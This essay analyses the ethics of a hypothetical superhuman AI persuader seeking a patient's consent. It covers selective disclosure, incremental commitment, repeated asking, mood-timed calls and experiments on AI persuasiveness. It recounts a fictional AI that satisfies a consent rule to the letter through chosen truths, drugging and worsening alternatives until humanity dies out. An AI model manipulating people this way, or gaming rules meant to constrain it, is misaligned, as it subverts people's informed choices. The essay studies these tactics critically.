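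Many real persuaders would care about both getting an acceptance and getting the right decision. Suppose a persuader gives the first a weight w and the second 1 − w. Each person who accepts because of a false positive adds w to its payoff and subtracts 1 − w, so it uses the perfect test if w is below one half and the three-in-seven test if w is above. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump in an example about lobbying. A lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the policy that is best for society and a fixed position of the lobbyist's own. The lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything if the public interest has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less. This choice doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed position is.

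This is reassuring when the bias is small, because a persuader whose makers partly rewarded it for sign-ups might still test people honestly. But it also means anyone inspecting its tests would see no sign of a growing bias until the tests suddenly became as misleading as Ruth would tolerate.

Good intentions aren't quite enough either. If the test is perfect, Ruth and the persuader agree on what each person should do once the result is known. But suppose the best available test can only sort people into two groups, one where the treatment suits four in five and one where it suits one in five. The persuader thinks a one-in-five chance of fifteen healthy years is worth taking, and Ruth doesn't, so it has a reason to blur the test for her own good. If it gives a positive result to equal numbers from the two groups, a positive result still means an even chance that the treatment suits her, and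 Ruth accepts.

None of this works on someone who would refuse even if she were certain the treatment suited her. If Ruth refuses because she doesn't want to depend on the persuader, no medical test result will change her answer. The persuader would have to find facts about dependence.

### What Ruth has to know

The most important assumption is that Ruth knows how the persuader designed the test. This is sometimes realistic. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that the major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. The model also assumes that Ruth and the persuader start from the same estimate, and that the persuader reports the result truthfully. But as long as the persuader couldn't fake a result, it could withhold one without changing the outcome, because Ruth knows about the test and would presumably take silence as bad news.

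*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies persuasion when the listener can't be sure that a report is genuine. In one example, a central bank publishes either its official report or, with some probability, a message chosen by the country's leader. A firm has to decide how much to invest without knowing which it has read. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody replaced her test result with a positive one. The three-in-seven test then fails to convince her, because 640 people in 1,000 would see a positive result and the treatment would suit only 300 of them, or 47 percent. The persuader has to make the test more accurate to compensate. If Ruth puts the chance of tampering above three in seven, even a perfect test can't convince her. A persuader's reputation for tampering can therefore deprive the 300 people of a treatment that would have helped them, even when the test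 is honest.

The persuader also has to know how sure Ruth needs to be before she accepts. A human doctor who knew only that her threshold was between 0.4 and 0.6 would have to aim for 0.6 to be certain of convincing her, and then only half of the people like her would accept. A superhuman persuader who knows the threshold is exactly 0.5 can aim for that, and 60 percent will accept.

Ruth has some defences. After a positive result she is right at her threshold, so the slightest contrary evidence from an independent doctor would change her answer. She could also announce in advance that she will refuse unless the test leaves no doubt. If she sticks to this, the persuader's best option is the perfect test, because any other gets it nothing. But sticking to it is difficult, because the persuader could offer a slightly less blurred test, where a positive result would make accepting her better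 choice, and wait for her to give in.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with this kind of listener gets the persuader a better result. However eloquent the persuader is, it can't get more than 60 percent of perfect reasoners in Ruth's position to accept. If it gets 90 percent, it must be doing something besides informing perfect reasoners who know its methods. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that limited rationality may be part of the reason when persuasion systematically harms the people it targets.

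### Leaving out the other side

Most people don't know what a persuader has decided not to tell them. Suppose there are twenty relevant facts about whether the treatment suits Ruth. Ten each double the odds that it does, and the other ten each halve them. If she hears all twenty, her estimate stays at 30 percent, where it started. But if the persuader mentions only two favourable facts and she treats them as a fair sample, her estimate rises to 63 percent. After five, it is 93 percent. Everyone like Ruth would accept, including the 700 people whom the treatment doesn't suit, and the persuader would have said nothing false.

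If Ruth knew that the persuader mentioned only favourable facts, and that it always had at least five, she would learn nothing from hearing five. She is misled because she is mistaken about how it chose the facts.

The persuader might have a more sympathetic reason for leaving something out. Suppose it knows that a doctor who helped develop the treatment has refused it for purely personal reasons. It doesn't mention the doctor because it worries that Ruth will give the refusal too much weight. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it. Someone tries to persuade another person of a claim they sincerely believe is true and justified. They know of something accurate that the other person might take as important evidence against the claim, and they deliberately withhold it for fear that it will mislead. The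 other person has no compelling reason to expect them to withhold it.

The last condition makes the definition narrower than it may seem. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesman will praise the product, so neither case is rational manipulation. The three-in-seven test leads half of those who accept into a mistake, but it isn't rational manipulation either, because Ruth knows how the persuader designed it. Breakey allows that influence outside the definition can still be wrong, perhaps for the same reasons that rational manipulation is.

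Emphasis doesn't count as suppression either. A speaker can't mention everything, and may spend the time available on what seems most important. Breakey thinks this excuse weakens in long or repeated conversations, because the speaker will eventually have a chance to mention the missing fact. The excuse is especially poor for a persuader that never gets tired, although Ruth's patience is still limited. Putting the doctor's refusal in the small print would count as suppression if the persuader did it so that she wouldn't notice.

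Breakey's main objection concerns consent. Ruth probably wants to weigh everything she would consider relevant, and the persuader is withholding something because she would consider it relevant. The tactic fails Breakey's "sunlight test" because it stops working once she understands it. Breakey also objects that it disrespects her ability to think for herself. Someone who shares an awkward fact can explain why it shouldn't count, and might learn from the answer. A superhuman persuader is unlikely to learn any medicine from Ruth, but it could learn why she cares what the doctor did.

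If the persuader is right about the doctor, leaving him out may give Ruth a more accurate picture, since people overreact to striking anecdotes. But the persuader is unusually good at explaining things. If it can't get her to see why the doctor's refusal is irrelevant, even with unlimited patience, that is some evidence that the refusal is relevant to her.

The persuader may think Ruth can tell that it is arguing for one side. But if it also sends her test results and reminds her about her prescriptions, she could reasonably take it for an impartial adviser. It could avoid the misunderstanding by saying, "I'm going to give you the case for the treatment. Ask me for the case against it whenever you like."

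### One small step at a time

The order of the twenty facts makes no difference to a perfect reasoner who hears all of them, because each favourable fact doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them. But the timing of the persuader's request for an answer matters a great deal. If the persuader gives Ruth five favourable facts first and then offers her the form, she signs. It could tell her the other fifteen the next day and truthfully say that it had withheld nothing.

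Ordinary people also tend to treat "probably" as "yes". Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely to be right if the ones before it are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Someone who treats each likely step as certain will end up confident in an argument that is probably wrong.

The steps can also be actions. Ruth might agree to a blood test because it commits her to nothing. Then she agrees to discuss the result, since she has it anyway. She tries one dose to see how she feels, and accepts the next because the first went well. Each decision makes sense given the one before, but she has never considered whether she wants the treatment every year for life. If the persuader had asked her that at the start, she would have said no.

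Good teachers also lead people by small steps to conclusions they would have rejected at first. A student who is sure that 0.999... is less than 1 can learn from a few lines of algebra that the two are equal. But the student can check every line, and no teacher could reach the opposite conclusion by equally sound steps. If the persuader could have led Ruth to refuse by equally reasonable steps, then her acceptance mostly reflects what the persuader wanted.

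It would help to tell Ruth in advance that the persuader hopes she will have the treatment every year. She could then decide whether to take the first step with that in mind, and notice when a later step commits her to more than it seems to.

### An AI that needs permission

*Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by the writer Iceman, is about an AI that needs people's consent and is extremely good at getting it. According to TV Tropes' summary, a games company builds the AI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its only drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It works out how to move human minds into the game permanently, which destroys the body, but it may do this only to people who agree. Nearly everyone eventually agrees, and the human species dies out.

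The AI may tell the company's employees only what it believes to be true, but it easily works within this rule by choosing which facts to mention and which images to describe them with. With David, who is lonely, it dwells on his lack of success at dating. It also follows its other restrictions only literally, so it counts a person as consenting once they say the right words, even if they aren't informed.

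Lars, who has grown rich from the game, shows how much the order of events can affect what a person will accept. He moves into the game and spends a miserable month as a pony. He then learns that the AI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, though he would have refused this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change, and then realises that it did, by letting him be miserable for a month first.

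The AI also uses methods other than selected truths. TV Tropes notes that the story suggests it got Lars drunk by putting a large amount of alcohol into his blood, which hardly anyone would call persuasion. It also benefits as more people, including essential workers, leave for the game, because life gets worse for everyone who stays and Lars's money buys less and less. The AI insists that it isn't coercion to put people in a situation where their own choices make them more likely to join, but that is doubtful when the AI has made the alternative worse, much as it would be if Ruth's persuader closed the ordinary hospitals.

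A story can't show that any of this would work on real people, because its author decides who gives in. Even in this story, the last man on Earth refuses until he dies. But the story does show that an AI could follow a consent rule to the letter while defeating the rule's purpose. *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, mentions that readers split about evenly over whether the outcome was a utopia or a horrifying dystopia.

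### Whether argument differs from hacking a mind

Two readers of the story argued online about what the AI should be allowed to do to Lars, who mostly drinks and has sex once he is in the game. One thought a truly good AI would help him grow. The other replied that Lars might be content and not want to be otherwise, in which case the AI should leave him alone.

The defender of Lars distinguished two ways of changing someone. An AI may tell Lars facts he doesn't know, point out that two of his preferences conflict, or offer him a new moral argument. It may not hum a tune that exploits a flaw in his brain to overwrite a preference, much as a computer attack uses carefully chosen input to overwrite part of a program's memory. If an argument changes his mind, he is still recognisably himself because the new view follows from his old ones, whereas the tune replaces him with a different person.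 The defender conceded that this distinction isn't found in nature and exists because people care about it, but an AI still may not avoid it by first making them stop caring.

The critic compared the permitted methods to a word ladder, the puzzle in which a player changes one letter at a time. "Cold" becomes "cord", then "card", then "ward", then "warm". Every step is a proper word, but the last means the opposite of the first. The critic argued that nobody's preferences are perfectly consistent, and that a powerful AI could exploit any inconsistency using only permitted methods, so it would rarely need the tune to get the same result. The critic also argued that people couldn't forbid "hacking" precisely enough to stop this, because the AI would find another route that their definition didn't cover, and asked why anyone should prefer one route to the other if the result is the same.

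The critic seems right that the list of permitted methods is too generous. It includes pointing out a conflict between two preferences, but such a conflict can usually be resolved in more than one way. Suppose Ruth doesn't want her health to depend on the persuader, yet she already relies on it for her blood-pressure pills. She could conclude that a little more dependence doesn't matter, or that she should get her pills elsewhere. A persuader that mentions only the first possibility is using a good argument to push her toward accepting more dependence.

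The critic's last question has a better answer than the critic allows. The two routes lead to the same place only if the argument succeeds, and an honest argument can fail. If Ruth has a good reply, the persuader may have to drop the argument, whereas the tune would work whether or not she was right. An argument chosen solely because it will succeed with her loses much of this advantage, even if every sentence in it is true. (Whether a persuader may change what someone values, as opposed to what she believes, is a further question.)

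### Whether a consent rule restrains a superintelligence

In a separate discussion, people asked whether it would help to build a superintelligent AI that needed human consent for its plans. One participant imagined a strict version of the rule that banned threats, addiction and lies, even by omission, and thought the AI would still get its way fairly easily. It could introduce an alien idea through a familiar analogy, or lead up to it so slowly that no single step seemed strange. Another participant agreed and added that these methods might horrify people if they ever thought about them, but that this wasn't obviously a good enough reason to reject them. A third concluded that requiring consent was a bad idea.

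That conclusion seems too strong. In the example of the three-in-seven test, the persuader wants only acceptances, yet the need for consent still protects 400 of the 700 people whom the treatment doesn't suit. Without it, the persuader could treat all 1,000. The protection depends on people knowing how the persuader chose what to show them, and it disappears when they mistake five favourable facts for a fair sample. So a consent rule is worth having, but its value depends on what people know about the AI's methods and on whether the AI is trying to get a yes or to find out what they want.

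In another debate, a critic of such scenarios argued that people would refuse to let an AI engineer their choices if they knew it planned to. An AI that really needed consent for what it does would therefore also need consent for its methods of persuasion. The objection is a good one, but it requires the AI's designers to count persuasion as an action that needs permission, and the AI to describe its methods honestly. Ruth might well agree to see the evidence but refuse to see it in the order most likely to change her mind.

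## Asking again after a refusal

Suppose Ruth has seen the evidence, in an order she chose, and still says no. A month later the persuader calls her again. Most doctors would raise the subject a few times and then let it drop, if only because they are busy and find it awkward. The persuader is never busy or embarrassed, so it needs another way to decide whether to call again. That decision depends largely on why someone who has said no might answer differently the next time.

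### Why a no becomes a yes

The next call may tell Ruth something new, perhaps that a large trial has just reported its results or that a tablet has replaced the injection. Her own life may also have changed since the last call, for example if her brother has developed dementia. If she changes her mind for a reason like these, she is deciding as carefully as before, but with more information.

A call that contains nothing new can still make a claim feel truer, because people tend to believe what sounds familiar. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the 1977 study that first demonstrated it, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate their confidence in sixty plausible statements, some true and some false, on each of three occasions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. On a scale from one to seven, the average rating for these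 repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about the same. If the persuader mentions every month that the treatment is safe, Ruth may grow more confident that it is without learning anything new. The rise in the study was small and concerned trivia, so the effect probably matters most for claims that she never thinks to question.

Repeated requests may also wear her down. One explanation is ego depletion, the theory that willpower is a limited resource. Baumgart and Rahal, in *Ego Depletion*, trace it to four experiments published in 1998, in which people who had just exercised self-control had less of it for the next task. Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009), in *Acts of Benevolence*, applied the theory to charity appeals in six experiments and found that people with weakened self-control were more likely to agree. Some of these experiments used the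 foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with small requests and works up to a large one. Saying yes to the small requests was enough to weaken self-control.

A later replication led by Martin Hagger across 23 laboratories failed to find the ego depletion effect, according to the University of Cologne. *Is Ego Depletion Real?* (Friese et al., 2018) finds the evidence inconclusive despite several hundred published studies.

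Ruth could give in without running out of willpower, though. Suppose the persuader rings every week for thirty years and each call takes ten minutes. She would spend 260 hours saying no, and she could end the calls by saying yes once. Wanting her evenings back is a sensible reason to accept, but it has nothing to do with the treatment. The calls make refusing a burden, so the offer no longer meets the condition that a nudge mustn't make any option much more burdensome.

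Finally, Ruth might say no on most days but yes when she is lonely or has just watched a frightening documentary. A persuader that calls often enough will eventually reach her at such a time, even if nothing it says affects her.

### Fifty chances to say yes

Suppose Ruth would say yes to 5 percent of requests, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that she says no fifty times in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one yes in fifty requests is about 92 percent. The chance of at least one yes passes 50 percent at the fourteenth request.

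| Chance of a yes on each occasion | At least one yes in 10 requests | In 50 requests | In 1,560 requests (weekly for thirty years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 79% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the persuader treats a yes as final but reopens every no, a yes is very little evidence of what someone wants. Suppose half the people it asks are keen and would accept on 95 percent of occasions, while the other half are reluctant and would accept on 5 percent. If it asks everyone once, 95 percent of those who accept are keen. If it keeps asking those who refuse, for up to fifty rounds in total, nearly everyone accepts, and only 52 percent of them are keen. Telling the two groups apart then requires a record of refusals as well as acceptances, because someone who accepts at the thirtieth request has already said no twenty-nine times.

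The calculation only works if the 5 percent describes how one person's answers vary. Suppose the health service rings 1,000 people and 50 accept. If everyone had a 5 percent chance of accepting on each call, fifty rounds of calls would sign up more than 900 people. But if 50 people wanted the treatment and the rest never will, the other forty-nine rounds would sign up no one else. If Ruth's refusal is settled, she is presumably much closer to the second case. Even so, a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will lapse and accept on any given call adds up over thirty years of weekly calls, and a lapse wouldn't mean that her values had changed.

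A human caller has to ask Ruth many times because it is hard to tell which days she is in the mood to accept. If the persuader can recognise those days, it needs to call only once. Ruth, and anyone checking how often it calls, would see a single polite request. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much the persuader relies on her moods.

If Ruth accepts on the tenth call because a trial has just answered her main worry, her nine earlier refusals don't count against her yes, because she gave them before she had the answer. The delay is irrelevant if she would have accepted on the first call knowing what she knows now. This reasoning holds only if the persuader also calls with bad news about the treatment. Otherwise, Ruth is hearing a biased selection of the evidence, spread over several years.

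It also helps if Ruth can give the good back. The treatment is yearly, so she can stop, but how much this protects her depends on how often anyone asks whether she wants to. Suppose the persuader asks every month whether she would like to start or, if she is already enrolled, to continue. If she still says yes 5 percent of the time, she will be enrolled about 5 percent of the time, which matches how often she wants to be. If the persuader instead asks every month while she is refusing but only once a year after she accepts, she will be enrolled about 39 percent of the time, although her wishes haven't changed.

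Consent to something irreversible, such as an operation, needs to be more reliable, because Ruth can't undo a mistake. But a refusal can become irreversible too. If the treatment worked only for people who started before seventy, it would be easy to justify one more call just before Ruth turned seventy.

### When parents hesitate about vaccines

Doctors who recommend childhood vaccines regularly have to decide whether to ask again after a parent refuses. In *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits*, Opel, Heritage and Taylor (2013) analysed 111 filmed conversations between parents of young children and 16 clinicians in the Seattle area. They deliberately included many parents with doubts, so about half scored as hesitant on a questionnaire.

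About three quarters of the clinicians' openings assumed the child would have the vaccines, as in "Well, we have to do some shots". The rest left the decision more open, for example by asking what the parent wanted to do. Overall, 41 percent of parents resisted, with 26 percent resisting after a presumptive opening and 83 percent after an open one. Opel and colleagues had expected the opposite. Clinicians used open questions more often with hesitant parents, which may explain part of the gap, but among hesitant parents alone the figures were still 30 and 89 percent. After adjusting for several such differences, the odds of resistance were 17.5 times as high with an open question. This estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 253.5.

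Just over half of the parents counted as resisting turned down some or all of the vaccines outright. The others said they didn't know, mentioned an obstacle such as a flight the next day, or raised a question or concern, which could be as mild as "That's a lot of shots". So a presumptive opening may discourage parents from asking questions as well as from refusing.

When parents resisted, half of the clinicians pressed their original recommendation, for example by saying that the child really needed the shots. Of the 19 parents they pressed, 9 accepted straight away, including 6 of the 8 who weren't generally hesitant but only 3 of the 11 who were. A second request may mainly move people whose objections are weak, although 19 parents are too few to be sure. The clinicians also chose whom to press, and pressed much more often after an outright rejection than after a milder reaction, so the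 study can't show how many of the 9 would have accepted without being pressed.

People can also agree without changing their minds. *Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) draws this distinction using recordings from a Norwegian hospital. In one, a cancer patient wants to avoid a drug that can cause numbness. The doctor explains how to prevent severe numbness and why the alternative is riskier for her, and the patient says she now feels the doctor's choice is best. Fleisje calls this convincing. In another, a man about to have a kidney stone operation dreads the needle for a spinal block and wants a general anaesthetic. The doctor asks about his fears and argues for the spinal block. He asks about the general anaesthetic again, she argues some more, and he hesitantly agrees. Fleisje calls this persuading, in a narrower sense than usual, because the man consents to something he still doesn't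 want.

Fleisje considers this kind of persuasion paternalistic but not always wrong. It is paternalistic because the doctor refuses to accept the patient's preference as decisive. A consent form looks the same whether the patient was convinced or worn down, and Fleisje admits that a doctor can't know for certain which happened. But the doctor can ask the patient what changed their mind, and so can the persuader if Ruth says yes on the ninth call. If she answers "You obviously aren't going to stop" rather than "You explained the side effects", she was probably worn down.

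Medical advice is divided on how hard clinicians should push vaccination. Opel and colleagues suggested that clinicians might need to reconsider open questions if they lead to fewer vaccinations. Leask and colleagues replied that presumptive openings could damage trust, encourage mere acquiescence and ultimately reduce vaccination, according to *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy*. *Communicating with parents about vaccination* lists the "righting reflex", the urge to change people with information and persuasion, as unhelpful and recommends asking permission to discuss the subject. The American Academy of Pediatrics has since combined the two approaches. Its 2024 report covers both presumptive language and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for change, according to *Successful Interventions to Improve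 Pediatric Vaccine Uptake in Hesitant Cohorts*.

The case for pressing a parent is stronger than for pressing Ruth, because a baby can't decide for itself and many of the diseases are contagious. Ruth is deciding about her own body, and her refusal endangers nobody else.

### When giving reasons becomes an insult

Suppose instead that the persuader doesn't rely on her moods or tiredness, and every call consists of good arguments. Many philosophers would not object, since they contrast rational persuasion with paternalism. But Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can itself be paternalistic.

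In the argument Fleisje quotes, this happens when the persuader meets three conditions. It acts out of concern for the other person and distrust of her judgment. By giving its reasons, it conveys that she isn't capable enough of finding or weighing them herself. It also deprives her of a chance to engage with the reasons independently. A philosophy teacher who announces the answer before the students have had time to think does something similar to the third, even if the answer is right.

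A first call to Ruth needn't meet these conditions, since she may never have heard of the treatment, but the fortieth probably does. By then she has heard the arguments and thought about them, so another call seems to convey only that she must have got it wrong.

The persuader's distrust might be justified when Ruth is wrong about a side effect, because the persuader knows far more medicine than she does and makes fewer mistakes. Fleisje makes a similar point about doctors, who usually know more than their patients and don't insult anyone by believing so. Patients often need help with their reasoning, too. The case for distrust is much weaker when Ruth doesn't want to depend on the persuader, because knowing more medicine doesn't make it a better judge of how much her independence should matter to her.

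Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable, but thinks it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This seems to handle some cases better. The persuader may keep arguing if Ruth says she enjoys it, even if it privately doubts her judgment, but must stop if she asks it to, however highly it thinks of her. On Davis's view, it also matters exactly what she refused. She might turn down the treatment and still be happy to discuss it, so her first no doesn't settle whether the persuader may ring again. The persuader can ask her, and her answer should be much easier to respect than her refusal of the treatment.

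Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, defends rational persuasion by arguing that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal. Bondy thinks that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs. A persuader that accepted this defence would have to check whether its own calls meet the ideal. Sending Ruth an argument and leaving her alone with it for a month seems much closer to it than answering each of her doubts before she has finished expressing it.

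In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall describes a problem that politeness wouldn't solve. It arises when people keep a belief largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, but take pride in having reasoned their way to it. The argument is mainly about politics, but Marshall extends it to some religious disputes. Suppose Ruth's faith forbids the treatment and also connects her to nearly all of her friends. The persuader could discuss only the theology, which would be insensitive to what she stands to lose. It could tell her that she believes the doctrine because of her friends, which would be uncivil. Or it could reassure her about her friends while appearing to talk about theology, which would be manipulative.

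Marshall, who calls this view "pro-persuasion", thinks the disrespect is sometimes worth it, though the persuader may owe the other person something afterwards. Fully informed consent can remove the disrespect altogether. Ruth might well agree to one frank conversation about her faith and her friends, but she is less likely to have agreed to one every month.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) add that someone with good arguments may lack the standing to offer them. In their example, Bertha has an unplanned pregnancy, and Alice, an acquaintance, has excellent arguments for one of her options. If Bertha has just found out, she needs time to think. If she has already made a firm decision, Mitchell and Douglas consider the arguments even more disrespectful, because offering them implies that she chose badly. The arguments may also make her doubt her ability to make good decisions at all, a harm the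 persuader could easily overlook if it counts only healthy years.

Mitchell and Douglas think the internet makes wrongful persuasion easier, because a persuader can quickly reach huge numbers of people and pick exactly the right audience. In a reply, Marin (2024) blames the environment, as the title *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* indicates. This could matter a great deal for human speakers, who rarely control the platforms they use. But Ruth's persuader decides when her phone rings and what appears on it, so it is responsible for much of her environment as well as its own arguments.

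### When giving up is the insult

Silence can also express distrust. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation, who stops at a diner and meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready but decides she is too irrational to follow it, and says nothing. Galley thinks this treats Rebecca paternalistically, and that people have a defeasible duty not to withhold moral arguments from others merely because they distrust their ability to reason.

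Medical ethicists have made a related case for doctors who argue with their patients. Fleisje quotes Julian Savulescu's view that a doctor should be an "argument-provider" as well as a provider of facts. John Stuart Mill strongly opposed forcing people to do things for their own good, but Cholbi (2016) lists remonstrating, reasoning, persuading and entreating among the means he permitted. A doctor who accepts a patient's first refusal without discussion might be respecting her decision, but might also not care much what happens to her.

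It would be a mistake to conclude from this that persistence is always respectful.

 

Galley's argument concerns why someone stays silent. The persuader insults Ruth, as David insults Rebecca, if it stops ringing because it has written her off, but not if it stops because she has heard the case and asked it to. The duty also seems to weaken with each attempt. One serious conversation shows Ruth that the persuader thinks she can follow an argument, and it is unclear what a second identical one would add.

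Galley also describes a way of arguing that fails to return respect. The speaker expects the listener to understand the reasons but leaves her no room to argue back, as when someone tells her to stop arguing and just think about it. A superhuman persuader would welcome Ruth's objections and answer every one of them very well, but if nothing she could say would change its mind about what she should do, she has little more room than Galley's listener. It could give her more room by telling her before the conversation which answers would lead it to drop the subject.

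### Open nagging

Suppose the persuader does none of this and just nags. It calls her every week and says openly that it hopes to change her mind. Like the teenager who wants a phone, it hides nothing, so it is hard to count this as manipulation under the hidden-influence test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is also hard under accounts based on trickery, since the target doesn't seem to end up with a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Under accounts based on pressure, nagging is a clear case of manipulation.

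An earlier paper by Michael Cholbi, also described in the Encyclopedia, may help the trickery accounts. Cholbi suggests that ego depletion, which wears down people's resistance, could lead them to form faulty intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If Ruth said yes because she was worn out, she would then have a faulty intention even if all her beliefs were true. *Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) similarly objects to marketing that exploits depleted willpower, comparing it to spiking someone's drink to impair their judgment.

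Both arguments depend on a psychological theory that is in doubt. If willpower doesn't run down in this way, weekly calls aren't much like a spiked drink. A weaker form of Cholbi's point could still hold, because people sometimes agree to things just to end a conversation and regret it later. But someone who calmly decides that thirty years of phone calls would be worse than a yearly injection hasn't formed a faulty intention. The problem in her case is that the persuader made refusing burdensome, which only the pressure accounts identify.

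The tests give nearly the opposite results for a persuader that never nags. Suppose it rings Ruth only twice a year, is delightful company, and picks the evenings when she is most likely to give in. She feels no pressure. But the hidden-influence test now applies, because she can't easily find out why it rang that evening, and so does Gorin's, because her reasons played no part in the choice of date. The persuader could avoid both problems by letting Ruth choose when they talk.

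In *Manipulativeness*, Baron looks at character instead of individual acts. Aristotle thought of a virtue as a mean between two vices, so Baron treats manipulativeness as one vice and asks what the opposite one is. In Ruth's case, a plausible candidate is a persuader so anxious not to influence her that it stays silent after learning that she misread the leaflet. She could lose fifteen years as a result. On this approach, no particular number of calls is right for everybody. A good persuader, like a tactful friend, would ring Ruth again about the leaflet but not about her faith.

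### A persuader Ruth has known for years

After enough calls, the persuader is no longer a stranger to Ruth. It may also manage her prescriptions, book her train tickets and ask about her tomatoes. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe three things that might make this feel like a relationship: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither would be easy to replace, and earlier conversations shape later ones. They expect these impressions to become stronger as AI systems adapt to individual users and do more for them. They argue that the person's perception of a relationship is what mainly matters, whether or not the AI feels anything.

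In some ways this strengthens the persuader's position. Mitchell and Douglas allow close friends to give advice that would be out of place from an acquaintance, partly because a friend is likely to know what someone values most deeply. After ten years, the persuader may know that better than anyone. But a friend who brings up the same subject every week risks losing the friendship, and this limits how much most people persist. The persuader runs no comparable risk if Ruth depends on it for her prescriptions.

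Refusing also becomes harder. Fleisje mentions that patients may give in to please a doctor or avoid a confrontation, and Ruth has known the persuader for longer than most people know their doctors. She might accept because it seems ungrateful to keep saying no to something that has been kind to her. She might feel this way even if the persuader has never hinted at disappointment. It could tell her that nothing else it does for her depends on her answer, but she might not quite believe it.

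Human clinicians face a similar problem when parents refuse vaccines. In *When parents won't vaccinate their children*, Australian clinicians describe exploring parents' objections and offering information, while trying to protect the relationship so that the conversation can continue. The same approach would be more troubling in a persuader that kept Ruth's friendship mainly to ask her again.

A long relationship with the persuader may also change what Ruth wants. Kirk and colleagues point out that much research on AI alignment assumes people's preferences are stable and exist independently of the AI, when they can shift through the interaction. Suppose Ruth refuses at sixty because she doesn't want to depend on the persuader. By seventy she relies on it for nearly everything, finds her old objection a little quaint, and accepts. She might still accept with accurate information and any amount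 of time to think, and her acceptance would then be settled by the standard used for refusals.

Yet the persuader helped bring this about, even if it never mentioned the treatment in those ten years. People come to trust each other in much the same way, and they don't usually call that manipulation. It would be different if the persuader had taken over her prescriptions and train tickets to make her objection fade. One test is whether it would have given her the same help if it had known she would always say no.

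## How persuasive AI systems have been in experiments

Nobody has built a persuader like Ruth's, but researchers have tested how well existing AI systems change people's minds. In typed conversations, the best systems are now more persuasive than very skilled humans. Whether such a system could change Ruth's mind depends partly on what makes it more persuasive and partly on whether people would listen to it without being paid.

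### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with plans published before data collection, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes with a partner, without knowing whether it was a human or an AI, and rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

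The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues held a tournament for 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

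| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone. Measured the same way, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before their coaching.)

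Of the people who started out against a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans.

Most of the change didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them re-rated the positions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If Ruth's agreement faded in the same way, she might sign the form in March and be refusing again by Christmas.

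The fourth experiment measured what people did. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026) argues that this result is substantially overstated, because giving away pennies may not tell us much about real donations. That seems right, and a yearly injection is a bigger commitment than 21 pence. When the same people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

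### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues coached the 43 debaters who came back, to help them catch up with the AI. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims, but they moved people only 1 point further, which could easily be chance.

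Limiting the AI's speed and length made much more difference. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

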